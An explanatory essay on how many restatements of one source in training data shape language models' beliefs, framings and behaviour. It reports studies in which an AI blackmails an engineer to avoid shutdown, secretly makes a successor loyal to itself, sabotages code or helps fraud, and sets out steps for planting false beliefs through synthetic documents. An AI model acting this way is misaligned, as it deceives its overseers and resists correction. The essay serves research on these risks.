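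Models could avoid the problem by reporting that sources disagree, but they often don't. In Schuster's tests, most models seldom chose an option saying the question couldn't be answered. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) describes tests in which models searched a text of about 1,000 words that contained two conflicting answers. Almost every response gave one answer without mentioning the other. The prompt had asked for only a name, but when the researchers removed that instruction, the models still didn't mention most of the contradictions.

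Much weaker evidence links a model's judgment of a statement to how common the model estimates the statement to be. In *On Fact and Frequency*, van de Sande, Acar and colleagues (2025) added expressions of uncertainty, such as "possibly" or "it is believed", to false statements about the climate. Three models then stopped classifying about a quarter of the statements as false, and they were slightly more likely to do so for statements they estimated to be common. The link is only a correlation, and some of the additions changed what the sentence claimed, since "people believe X" can be true when X is false.

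### Planting a claim with thousands of documents

Researchers have come closer to testing a derivative cluster by writing one themselves. In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, they train a finished model on many machine-written documents that all treat a false claim as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, adapted a method that Rowan Wang and colleagues had published earlier that year. It works like this:

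1. Write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, including background and consequences.
2. Have a language model propose types of document, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and then ideas for each type.
3. Have it write the documents, then criticise and revise them.
4. Mix them with an equal number of ordinary web pages and train the model on both.

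The description in the first step is in effect a source text, and everything the model writes from it forms a derivative cluster. For most experiments, the researchers produced 40,000 documents per claim, averaging about 500 tokens each, and used them to train Llama 3.3 70B, which had already been through post-training.

None of the documents contained independent evidence, but the model often came to answer as if the claim were true. Researchers call this a belief, meaning something a model consistently asserts and relies on across questions and tasks, without implying anything about its inner life.

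Slocum and colleagues trained models on sets of 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. The models usually began to answer in line with the documents' claim somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 million to 5 million tokens. Adding more documents still strengthened the effect for implausible claims and on harder tests. For more plausible claims, repeating far fewer documents more often did not weaken the result. For one implausible claim, using 2,000 documents instead of 40,000, with the same amount of training, lowered the share of answers in line with it from 80% to 50%.

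The researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed how many different prompts they used to write them. When all 40,000 were paraphrases of the original description, they worked about as well as varied documents on direct questions about the claim. But training on varied documents made the model much more likely to use the claim in related tasks. This fits the finding by Lee, Huang and colleagues that new explanations teach a model more than paraphrases do. For the canal book, this suggests that close summaries could be enough for a model to repeat the verdict on the engineers, while essays, lessons and comparisons would help it apply that verdict to other canals.

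The credibility of the supposed sources had little effect. Results were about the same whether the researchers rewrote the documents to cite well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the claim somewhat on some tests. Stating the claim clearly and consistently across documents mattered more than making the documents look realistic.

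This seems to conflict with the evidence that models learn which sources are reliable. One possible explanation is that all the documents in each run supported the same claim, so the model had no opposing documents to compare them with. Li's model, in contrast, trained on two conflicting versions that differed in style.

These results don't show how much text would be needed in pretraining. The 300 canal reviews total about 320,000 tokens, which is less than the smallest amount that usually worked in these experiments, and pretraining would spread them among trillions of other tokens. In the fine-tuning, planted documents made up half of the texts and came after all the model's other training. On the other hand, many of the planted claims conflicted with something the model had already learned, while a little-known canal might have no established account.

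### How researchers test a planted belief

A model that repeats a claim may not use it for anything else. In one of Slocum and colleagues' examples, the false claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. They tested whether the model applied it in three kinds of task:

- **Practical tasks:** writing code for a smart oven, for example.
- **Consequences:** describing safety rules for commercial bakeries, without any mention of the claim in the question.
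- **Rough estimates:** working out a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long its ovens last.

They also challenged the model. In one test, they told it that its recent training had included something false and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. In others, they asked it to find the errors in a text that repeated the claim, or had another model argue against the claim over four turns of conversation.

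Planted claims survived most of these challenges unless they were obviously false, and the model often defended them with details from the documents. When a claim was supplied only in the prompt, the model used it in related tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. Fine-tuning also did more than teach the model to pretend the claim was true. A model asked to pretend gave answers consistent with the claim when questioned directly, but the claim held up much less well when the model had to examine its own reasoning.

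More reasoning didn't consistently reduce the false answers either. The researchers tested this with a different model, Qwen3 32B, varying the length of its reasoning up to about 1,200 tokens. In one case, the reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350 °F, but the answer was still 450 °F.

The last tests used probes, which are simple classifiers that try to tell true statements from false ones using the numbers inside the network. Probes trained on ordinary facts usually classified the planted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. A stricter probe, trained to detect planted falsehoods, caught most of them but missed the most plausible ones. The researchers ran this test on a smaller model with 8 billion parameters.

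Plausibility was the main reason some claims held and others failed:

| Kind of claim | Example | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its bid to join BRICS in January 2025 | Held up, and the stricter probe missed every case |
| Believable but false earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Held up, and the stricter probe missed three of five |
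| Technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held up when challenged, but the stricter probe caught it |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often failed when challenged |

The model's answers could also be inconsistent. After training on the false law of gravity, it used that law to solve physics problems but identified it as wrong when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The probability that the original model assigned to a false answer predicted fairly well whether the model would adopt the claim after training, explaining about 60% of the variation on most tests.

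By this standard, the canal book's thesis should be easy to plant, because it is plausible, few other facts contradict it, and most readers couldn't show that it was wrong. But these experiments planted isolated facts. Slocum and colleagues point out that they didn't test larger belief systems or views about what ought to happen, both of which are closer to a framing. None of the fine-tuning documents defended the true account, so the experiments show how a new claim can displace an old one, which may differ from how a model weighs two accounts it learns together.

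### Later experiments

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to avoid retraining a model for each claim. They trained a single model on documents about thousands of false claims, with each claim in a special tag before its document. They then placed a new claim in the tag and tested whether the model would treat the claim as its own knowledge. They counted a response as a success only if it relied on the claim and did not mention the tag or the prompt.

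On simple questions, the success rate for new claims was 9% before training, 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. The number of documents per claim mattered less. In a smaller experiment with 40 training claims, success rose from 21% with 10 documents per claim to 28% with 100 and 32% with 500. These rates measure how well a general habit carries over to new claims, so they don't mean that 100 documents are enough to teach a model a particular claim.

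Sutradhar and Roger also trained separate models, each on 10,000 documents about a single claim. These models were better at keeping to the claim when a user said that reliable sources contradicted it. Repetition in the training data again had a stronger effect than a statement in the prompt. The researchers also checked how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" registered in the models' internal states. Models trained on a single claim showed little trace of these words when repeating it, but did show them for other false claims.

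Training on one claim also made these models worse at telling real people, places and things from invented ones, while the model trained with tags kept most of that ability. Thousands of documents that support one falsehood can evidently change more than a model's answers about that falsehood. Most of these experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters, and obviously false claims were again hard to plant.

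Facts are still easier to test than views. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on conversations that expressed either liberal or conservative beliefs. The models' answers shifted more on questions close to the training topics than on distant ones, but the training also affected results on a separate test of gender bias. This suggests that repeated opinions can influence answers on other subjects, though less so as those subjects become more distant.

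## What this means for models' views on AI risk and politics

A model's "view" on AI risk can mean its answers to questions about the danger, the framing it uses when nobody has suggested one, or its behaviour when a prompt gives it the role of an AI system with a choice to make. Restatements of one source could change any of these without changing the others. The most direct experiment so far changed models' behaviour by adding millions of documents about AI to their pretraining data, but it didn't test their opinions or framing.

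Each of the three needs its own kind of test:

| What the test measures | Example prompt | What researchers score |
|---|---|---|
| Stated opinion | How likely is AI to cause human extinction? | The number, or whether the model agrees |
| First framing | What should a town council know about AI? | The problems, causes and remedies that the answer raises first |
| Behaviour as an AI | You are an AI that engineers plan to replace. What do you do? | How often the model chooses a harmful action |

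A model could put the chance of extinction at 10%, begin an essay on AI with a paragraph about jobs, and accept shutdown in every test.

### Likely clusters in writing about AI

Three works on AI risk have probably each led to many paraphrases, summaries and reviews. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) argues that a machine far more capable than people could be very hard to control, because almost any goal would give it reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. The scenario *AI 2027* tells a similar story as a forecast. In it, a system called Agent-4 is assigned to build its successor and plans to make it loyal to Agent-4 instead of to people. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers can't choose the goals their systems end up with, and that governments should stop the race to build superhuman AI.

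The borders between these clusters are hard to draw. Most of *AI 2027* is original, so it isn't a derivative text of *Superintelligence*, but both warn about machines that hide their aims from their makers. Texts from several sources would form one large group about losing control of AI if they were sorted by framing.

News articles can add to that group without endorsing its forecasts. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains the abilities an AI would need to escape control, such as planning over long periods and resisting shutdown. It also reports the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that current systems can't cause a loss of control. The article tells readers that the danger isn't here yet, but it still presents loss of control as the danger to ask about.

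At least three other framings compete with this one:

- **Present harms.** *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) lists lost skills, damaged relationships, harm to workers and environmental costs, and links them most strongly to general-purpose chatbots. On this view, the problem is what companies already sell, and the remedies include different designs and public policy.
- **Normal technology.** Narayanan and Kapoor expect large effects, but gradual adoption that leaves time to respond to accidents and misuse.
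- **Scepticism.** Some researchers consider superhuman machines unlikely or distant, or think the arguments about extinction are too speculative to guide policy. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyses the popular objections to such arguments, which include the complaint that they distract from existing harms.

Other framings of AI risk also have influential texts that are widely restated, so repetition doesn't necessarily favour the most alarming account. But an article that rejects the extinction scenario usually has to describe it first, so it partly restates both sides. No published count of the restatements of each framing is known, so their relative numbers are a guess.

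Experts disagree widely about the chance of an AI catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects estimates that range from 0% (the computer scientist Yann LeCun) to almost 100% (Yudkowsky). It also cites a survey that found two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard way to calculate such estimates. Even one person's figures vary. *The Economics of p(doom)* puts the estimate of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, at about 50%, while The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* quotes him as saying 10% to 20% within three decades.

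### The number that models give

Models disagree much less than experts do. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put one question to 241 models from 33 developers. It came word for word from a 2023 survey of AI researchers and asked for the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk ran each model five times at each of its reasoning settings and compared the averages at the default setting with the researchers' answers:

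| | 241 models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Range of the middle 90% | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

The 241 answers aren't independent, because models share much of their training data and some train on text that other models wrote. Someone who consulted ten chatbots could easily overlook this and conclude that 10% is the settled view. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar authorities. Kauk thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by later training.

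The narrow spread is consistent with amplification of a single source, but it is equally consistent with other explanations. The models would also agree closely if each averaged the same wide range of honest opinions. Many articles restate the 2023 survey, and the question's wording may have pointed models towards it. However, a model that repeated the survey's median would have answered 5%.

Two other patterns also have more than one possible explanation. Estimates from models released before March 5, 2026 had a standard deviation of 5.5 points, and those from later models 3.4, with no clear change in the average. The spread may have narrowed because newer models share more data or because their developers use more similar training methods. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, also gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at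 the highest. If stronger models treat differently worded texts more alike, as the gradient experiments suggest, restatements might influence them more. But stronger models might also give higher estimates because they know more about AI or had different post-training.

Kauk used one English prompt, and different wording could change the results a great deal. The software company Opper informally polled 49 models, instructing them to ignore experts' estimates and build their own. The median answer was 21%, but the question covered catastrophes as well as extinction, so this figure isn't directly comparable with Kauk's.

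Kauk also asked for the most likely cause if the disaster happened, and 88% of answers were "rogue AI", meaning a loss of control. Another 10% named competition between companies or countries, and almost none named organisational failures or malicious use. The question had already made extinction the topic and offered only those four causes, so the answers may resemble the framing of *Superintelligence* partly because of the question's design. Someone who thinks extinction is nearly impossible and job losses matter far more might still choose "rogue AI" from that list.

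### What models bring up unprompted

A test of framing would have to use questions that don't mention the danger. Researchers could ask what a school, a town council or a new government should know about AI, using many wordings and several languages. They could then code each answer for the four parts of Entman's definition of framing and compare the results with how often independent sources use each framing. Neither Kauk's survey nor the pretraining experiment described below included such a test.

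Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models open questions about investments, courses, careers and start-ups. AI featured prominently in most of the models' lists of recommendations and was usually first when it appeared. In another test, the researchers changed only a job's title to one related to AI, and the predicted salary rose by about 10%. The models also overestimated how many degrees and other credentials AI programmes award, by about 28% more than for matched computing programmes.

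In everyday advice, models tend to present AI as an opportunity. This is consistent with a 10% risk of extinction, since a dangerous industry can still offer good careers. But it suggests that writing about extinction doesn't determine what models say about AI in general. One possible reason is that the web contains far more writing about AI in business and careers than about extinction.

### Changing how a model behaves as an AI

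The experiment on behaviour tests a hypothesis called *self-fulfilling misalignment*. Misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what people intend, such as deceiving developers or resisting shutdown. Under this hypothesis, a model learns from its training text how AI systems are supposed to behave, then behaves that way when a prompt identifies it as an AI. If most of the AIs in the text scheme against people, the model would be more likely to scheme.

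In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They first used a language model to turn the risks described in blog posts, podcast transcripts and textbook chapters about AI safety into 4,174 questions. Each question gives the model a situation and two actions, one of them misaligned but useful for many goals. In one question, based on the passage in *AI 2027* about Agent-4 and its successor, the model is designing its own replacement and can either give it the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values.

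For the 2,671 questions based on articles and similar texts, the researchers then generated documents about AIs in similar situations. On average, the AI took the misaligned action in 2,780 documents per question and the aligned one in 2,815. The documents included research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, science fiction and film summaries, and they explained why the AI had rejected the other option. The 1,503 questions based on textbooks had no documents of their own, so the researchers could use them to test whether any effect carried over to new situations.

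All the models trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of higher-quality data in a stage called midtraining. The four main versions differed in what this data contained about AI:

- The unfiltered model saw whatever the web contained.
- For the filtered model, the researchers removed most text about AI, which made up 9.3% of the pretraining data, and replaced it with repeats of other documents.
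- A third model saw the unfiltered data plus the misalignment documents, which made up about 1% of the total.
- A fourth saw the unfiltered data plus the same amount of alignment documents.

The researchers then gave every model the same post-training, which included fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and training on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, averaged over eight versions of the prompt. The figures after post-training are for prompts with no added instruction about the model's character.

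| Model | Article questions, before post-training | Held-out questions, before | Article questions, after post-training | Held-out questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Misalignment documents added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Alignment documents added | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |

The alignment documents had by far the largest effect. They cut misaligned choices from 45% to 9% on situations the documents covered, and from 40% to 6% on others. Much of the improvement remained after post-training. When a prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with added alignment documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model.

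### What the experiment says about volume

The researchers added many differently worded documents with the same message, and the models' behaviour followed it, which supports an effect of volume. None of the documents reported an independent discovery about how AIs behave. The effect also transferred to held-out questions, which fits the idea that what many texts share adds up while their differences partly cancel. The documents described thousands of situations, but in each set the AI behaved consistently well or consistently badly.

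However, the size of the effect didn't depend on volume alone. Similar amounts of text moved the results by 36 points in one direction and 6 in the other. The misalignment documents made no difference on held-out questions. After post-training, the model trained on them did better than the unfiltered model on both sets of questions. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to target in post-training if early training included plenty of it.

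Timing mattered too. In further runs, the researchers added only about 500 million tokens of misalignment documents, less than a tenth of the original amount, but added them near the end of training:

| Where the misalignment documents went | Article questions, before post-training | Article questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout pretraining and midtraining | 51% | 27% |
| Midtraining only | 67% | 45% |
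| An extra stage after midtraining | 74% | 46% |

When the documents came late in training, the harm carried over to the held-out questions and lasted through post-training. These two models then scored 38% and 39% on those questions, compared with 29% for the unfiltered model. Fewer restatements can therefore have a larger effect if they come late in training. The first row is the closer comparison for book reviews scattered through a corpus.

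Scores near 50% are also hard to interpret. Each question has two options, and the researchers presented them in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50%. The unfiltered model was the most biased by the order of the options, so some of the gap between its 45% and the filtered model's 31% may come from this bias rather than from stories about dangerous AI. Guessing can't explain the 74% after late misalignment documents or the 9% after alignment documents.

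Each situation also had much more text than one book would normally have. It had about 2 million tokens of documents, or nearly 4 tokens in every million. The canal book's reviews would make up about 0.02 tokens in every million of a 15-trillion-token corpus, a share more than 170 times smaller. All the situations also taught a common lesson about AI behaviour, which took up 1% of the data.

### Why behaviour isn't opinion

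The prompts described the models as AIs and had them choose an action. They didn't cover whether AI was dangerous, how likely a catastrophe was or which problems deserved attention. A model trained on stories about trustworthy AIs could choose the safe action every time and still put the risk of extinction at 10% or 50%.

The experiment didn't vary the framing, either. Both the alignment and misalignment documents discuss deception, power-seeking and resistance to shutdown, but in the alignment documents the AI decides against them. Both sets share the premise of *AI 2027* that what matters is whether powerful AIs will turn against their makers. Documents focused on present harms would have discussed call-centre workers or electricity use instead.

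The documents also restate situations from *AI 2027* and similar texts but leave out most of the arguments in them. For example, a question about designing a successor doesn't include the forecasts about company research and the race between countries. The experiment is therefore good evidence that repeated descriptions of a character can change how a model plays that character, but only indirect evidence that reviews of a book can lead a model to frame a subject as the book does.

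Tice and colleagues trained one model per condition, and their models were far less capable than the best current ones. Their post-training also left out the reinforcement learning that leading developers use.

### What Anthropic reported in 2026

Anthropic reached a similar view of training text while investigating why its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. In May 2026, the company said this behavior was primarily the result of "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026).

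*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026), the company's technical account, puts more of the blame on the company's safety training. Almost all of that training consisted of ordinary conversations rather than tasks in which the model used tools and acted on its own. The researchers think that when the model was given such a task, it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AI characters in pretraining. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved less when the AI in the test was called Claude than when it had another name.

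The researchers tried to change those expectations by training models on generated documents about Claude's constitution, where Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave, and on stories about admirable AIs. Although the stories weren't about blackmail, training on both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In further experiments on a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

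This shows that adding good portrayals helps, but not that bad ones caused the problem. The researchers didn't remove science fiction from a corpus and train a new model to see whether the blackmail stopped. The filtered model in the pretraining experiment is closer to that test, and its results are consistent with at most a moderate effect. Training can also reduce a behavior without reversing what caused it. For example, Kutasov and colleagues reduced misaligned choices from 22% to about 1%, averaged across three tests, using just 3 million tokens of conversations in which an assistant advises a user on an ethical dilemma.

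The two teams also got different results with fiction. Tice and colleagues found that adding stories with kind AI characters worked much worse than adding documents about specific dangerous situations, perhaps because much of a story is plot and scenery. Anthropic's stories helped, possibly because they described the character's reasons and feelings in detail and because its models were more capable.

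The Next Web (2026) reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the original test. The zeros for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are weaker evidence than they seem, because Anthropic had trained both models on very similar situations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four other kinds of failure in leading models, including sabotaging code and helping with fraud.

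Anthropic's persona selection model, a broader theory, describes how portrayals could have this effect. On this theory, pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, real and fictional, and the assistant users meet is one of them. Texts about AI would then matter because they describe the character the model will play. The same reasoning wouldn't apply to texts about the canal, since the model never has to act as an engineer who ignored the floods. Anthropic doubts whether the theory will still hold as post-training becomes longer and more intensive.

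### Political text and political answers

Politics offers a better comparison for opinions, because researchers can measure the same positions in a corpus and in a model. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues did this for the open model families OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025). They sampled documents from the training data and had language models classify each as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Between 4.5% and 6.2% of the pretraining documents leaned left or right, and left-leaning ones were 1.7 to 2.6 times as common as right-leaning ones.

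They then measured positions on eight issues, such as welfare, migration and the environment. For each issue, the corpus received this score:

stance = (documents in support − documents opposed) / (documents in support + documents opposed)

If 300 documents support a larger welfare state and 100 oppose it, the score is (300 − 100)/400, or 0.5. To score the models, the team asked them whether they agreed with 239 statements from European voting guides, using 72 versions of each statement and prompt and collecting 30 answers per version.

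Across the eight issues, models' scores had an average correlation of 0.88 with those of their training data. For OLMo 3, the correlation was already above 0.9 before post-training. For Pythia it was 0.66, which wasn't statistically significant, partly because the model gave many invalid answers.

These high correlations can't show that a corpus caused a model's positions. The four pretraining corpora have nearly the same pattern of stances (an average correlation of 0.96), so a model would probably match another model's corpus almost as well as its own. Correlation also can't detect amplification, because it would still be 1 if every position were twice as strong in the model as in its corpus. The stance score counts documents, so an opinion column that was reposted or rewritten forty times would be counted forty times.

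State media come closer to being a cluster of texts derived from one source. In China, the central government sometimes writes a script and directs newspapers to publish it. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 530,694 articles that followed such scripts and 198,872 from a state-approved news app for *State media control influences large language models*. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus, for documents that shared long passages with these articles.

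They found 3.1 million matching documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese documents, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the text had spread to other sites. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) extends this kind of search to state media in 114 languages.

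Waight's team gave Llama 2 13B additional pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents, followed by ordinary post-training in English. They then asked it in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. Unscripted state-controlled news, matched by topic and date, had a weaker effect, as did random web pages in Chinese.

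The effects differed even when the number of documents was the same, so volume can't be the whole explanation. Scripted articles may be more slanted, or more consistent with one another. Waight and colleagues expect an institution's influence to be strongest when it produces a lot of text, phrases its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language with little other training data. Llama 2 was trained on little Chinese text, so these articles had little other Chinese text to compete with.

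Commercial models show a pattern consistent with this. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. When the questions were about China, they rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions about other subjects. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within that country, models also tended to praise the government more in the local language when the press was less free. This is a correlation, and culture or ordinary patriotism could explain some of it.

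The researchers found the scripts by their shared wording, so the scripts are much closer to exact and fuzzy duplicates than book reviews are. Censorship also removes opposing texts, which book reviewers can't do. The study shows that one organisation's repeated message can influence a model's opinions, but not that free paraphrases would have been as effective.

### How much developers decide

Post-training could also explain all of these views. Developers choose examples of good answers, and they can decide how a model should respond to a question about immigration or extinction, regardless of what is on the web. Waight and colleagues point to recent cases of direct control, including one in which xAI admitted that a change to the software behind its chatbot Grok had steered it towards a particular political topic.

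Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed models' opinions through post-training. They asked 550 questions on 11 topics and recorded the probability that an answer was supportive, opposed or neutral. Fine-tuning on example conversations changed these probabilities quickly, and the changes depended on the examples used. On immigration, a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters became 38 points more likely to be neutral after training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Most of that change came in the first tenth of fine-tuning. After training on Alpaca, a set of generated instructions, the same model hardly became more neutral but was 15 points more likely to support immigration.

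Bhatia and colleagues found that the next stage, preference training on pairs of answers, rarely changed the opinions set by fine-tuning, because the preferred and rejected answers in a standard dataset usually expressed similar values. Some changes were still substantial, such as a 27-point rise in support for action on climate change with one method. When the researchers built a dataset whose paired answers clearly disagreed, preference training could reshape the models' opinions.

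These results show that a fairly small set of examples can override whatever position a model had after pretraining. But developers often use older models to write such examples. WildChat's answers came from ChatGPT, whose outputs depended on its own pretraining and post-training. A framing common in one model's corpus could therefore reach a second model through fine-tuning data, even if the second model's pretraining corpus were balanced.

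Post-training can also change how a model expresses a view more than it changes what the model has learned. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B continue 84 openings, such as "Medicare for All would", before and after post-training. Before post-training, the model often took a side, and the side depended on the opening. It called Medicare for All a disaster but described abortion access as a right. Afterwards, it gave neutral descriptions or listed arguments on both sides.

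Tam also measured the model's internal state along a direction that separates the tweets of Republican and Democratic members of Congress. After post-training, the range of scores was less than a quarter as wide, but the direction was still there, and pushing the model along it could make it produce partisan text again. Tam concludes that post-training had disconnected political leanings from the output without erasing them. The direction came from the post-trained model and may not mean the same thing in the model before post-training, which weakens the comparison. Tam also tested only one small model.

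Much of the apparent conflict between the balanced answers in Tam's study and the left-leaning positions other researchers report comes from the type of question asked. Voting guides and political quizzes make a model agree or disagree, while an open question lets it describe both sides. In Kauk's survey, a model that would normally say experts disagree likewise had to give a number.

A balanced answer can still have a framing. If someone asks about the future of AI and the model lists arguments for and against the idea that AI will cause human extinction, it takes no side but makes extinction the main issue. Training for neutrality might therefore remove opinions that developers can easily see but leave the model's choice of topic unchanged.

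Kutasov and colleagues' explanation of the blackmail test is that a model falls back on pretraining when its later training doesn't cover a situation. If so, developers' choices should dominate on subjects they have thought about, such as elections, abortion and probably AI risk. The balance of the pretraining corpus would have more influence on what a model says about the canal's collapse, which no developer is likely to have considered.

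For AI risk, comparing models before and after post-training could help show which stage produces their agreement. Ceron and colleagues made that comparison for politics and found that OLMo 3 leaned in the same general direction at both stages but took stronger positions after post-training. Kauk surveyed only models made for chat, instructions or reasoning. If the untuned versions of those models also gave answers close to 10% and blamed rogue AI, the agreement would probably come from pretraining. Post-training would be the more likely source if the untuned versions disagreed as widely as the researchers do.

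## Ways to stop one source from counting many times

A developer who finds a group of texts derived from one source can delete most of them, give them less weight, label them with their source, or add texts that frame the subject differently. Researchers have tried versions of all four, but they tested the models on loss, benchmarks, factual claims or behaviour. No known study has measured whether any of these methods changes how a model frames a subject.

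The essay about the failed bank has 400 restatements that blame the chairman, while 40 independent studies blame the regulator.

### Deleting all but one text

If the developer keeps only one text from the cluster, the essay's share of the documents falls from 91% to 2.4% (1 in 41). But if 100 of the restatements are hostile reviews, and one of them corrects the essay's date for a crucial loan, keeping only the essay would delete that correction along with the texts that merely repeat the argument.

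Software that deletes near-copies needs a rule for choosing which document to keep. The procedure in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) removes the one that ranks lower on source priority and document quality. Given a published essay and the texts derived from it, such a ranking would probably favor the essay over a blog post that corrects it. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) describes a different rule, which keeps the item most similar to the least-represented group in its cluster. That rule might keep a hostile review, but then the model's only training data about the essay would be a critic's account of it.

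A developer could also keep several texts from each cluster. The pipeline in the *xGen-small Technical Report* keeps a few near-copies so that later repeats can vary in wording. Keeping the essay, a good summary and the best criticism would give the cluster 3 texts out of 43, or 7%.

Heavy deletion also makes the essay harder to learn, because it removes most of the varied explanations of it. Lee, Huang and colleagues found that models learned a document's content better from varied explanations than from the original alone.

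### Sampling common text less often

Soft deduplication keeps every document but uses some of them less in training. He, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *SoftDedup*, proposed a version that works like this:

1. Train a 4-gram model on the corpus. This is a simple language model that predicts each token from the three before it.
2. Calculate each document's commonness, p, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the 4-gram model gives to its tokens. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, p is the cube root of 0.001, or 0.1.
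3. Sort the documents by commonness and divide them into groups of equal size. The main experiments used 20 groups.
4. Give each group k a sampling weight, so that training draws less often on common documents:

W_k = C × (1/p_k)^T

Here p_k is the commonness at the group's position in the sorted list, and C makes the weights add up to 1. The setting T controls how strongly the method favours uncommon text. In the main experiments, the least common group had about ten times the weight of the most common one. Twofold and fivefold differences worked less well.

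He and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 40 billion tokens from each of three web corpora. The table shows average accuracy on 12 tasks:

| Corpus | Earlier deduplication | Ordinary sampling | SoftDedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama CommonCrawl | Paragraphs only | 36.8% | 38.6% |
| SlimPajama CommonCrawl | MinHash | 37.4% | 38.4% |
| RefinedWeb | Exact matching and MinHash | 39.0% | 40.0% |

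SlimPajama is a version of RedPajama with near-copies removed, so the first two rows also compare deletion with reweighting. Deletion raised accuracy by 0.6 points and reweighting by 1.8, and doing both was no better than reweighting alone. On the two corpora already deduplicated with MinHash, SoftDedup reached the loss of ordinary training in 26% to 39% fewer steps. It also added little computation, since scoring 40 billion tokens took about seven hours on four processor cores, while training took at least 930 GPU hours.

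However, SoftDedup measures how common a document's *wording* is, four tokens at a time. A review that blames the chairman in fresh language may get as much weight as an independent study, and a study full of stock legal phrases could get less. The weights also differ by at most a factor of ten, so even if all 400 restatements were in the most common group and all 40 studies in the least common one, the two sides would only have equal total weight (400 × 1 = 40 × 10). The researchers tested loss and benchmark scores, so their results don't show how the method affects a disputed account.

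The "soft deduplication" in *CuraWeb* is the closest to a successor in name. It uses a weighted vote on the similarity of embeddings, but the vote only decides whether a document counts as a duplicate and doesn't give it an intermediate weight.

### Choosing a weight for the whole cluster

Once the developer knows which texts belong to a cluster, a simple rule can set their combined influence. It gives a cluster of m texts a total weight of m^a, where a is a number from 0 to 1. Each text in the cluster then has a weight of m^(a − 1). An independent study is a cluster of one, so its weight is 1 whatever the value of a. The essay's share is:

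400^a / (400^a + 40)

| a | Weight of each restatement | Weight of the cluster | Essay's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 400 | 91% |
| 0.75 | 0.22 | 89 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 20 | 33% |
| 0.25 | 0.011 | 4.5 | 10% |
| 0 | 0.0025 | 1 | 2.4% |

The exponent *a* sets how much discussion of a source adds to its weight. If *a* is 1, every review counts as a new source. If *a* is 0, an essay that 400 people thought worth writing about gets no more weight than one nobody discussed. At 0.5, discussion has diminishing returns, so four times as many restatements give the essay twice the weight.

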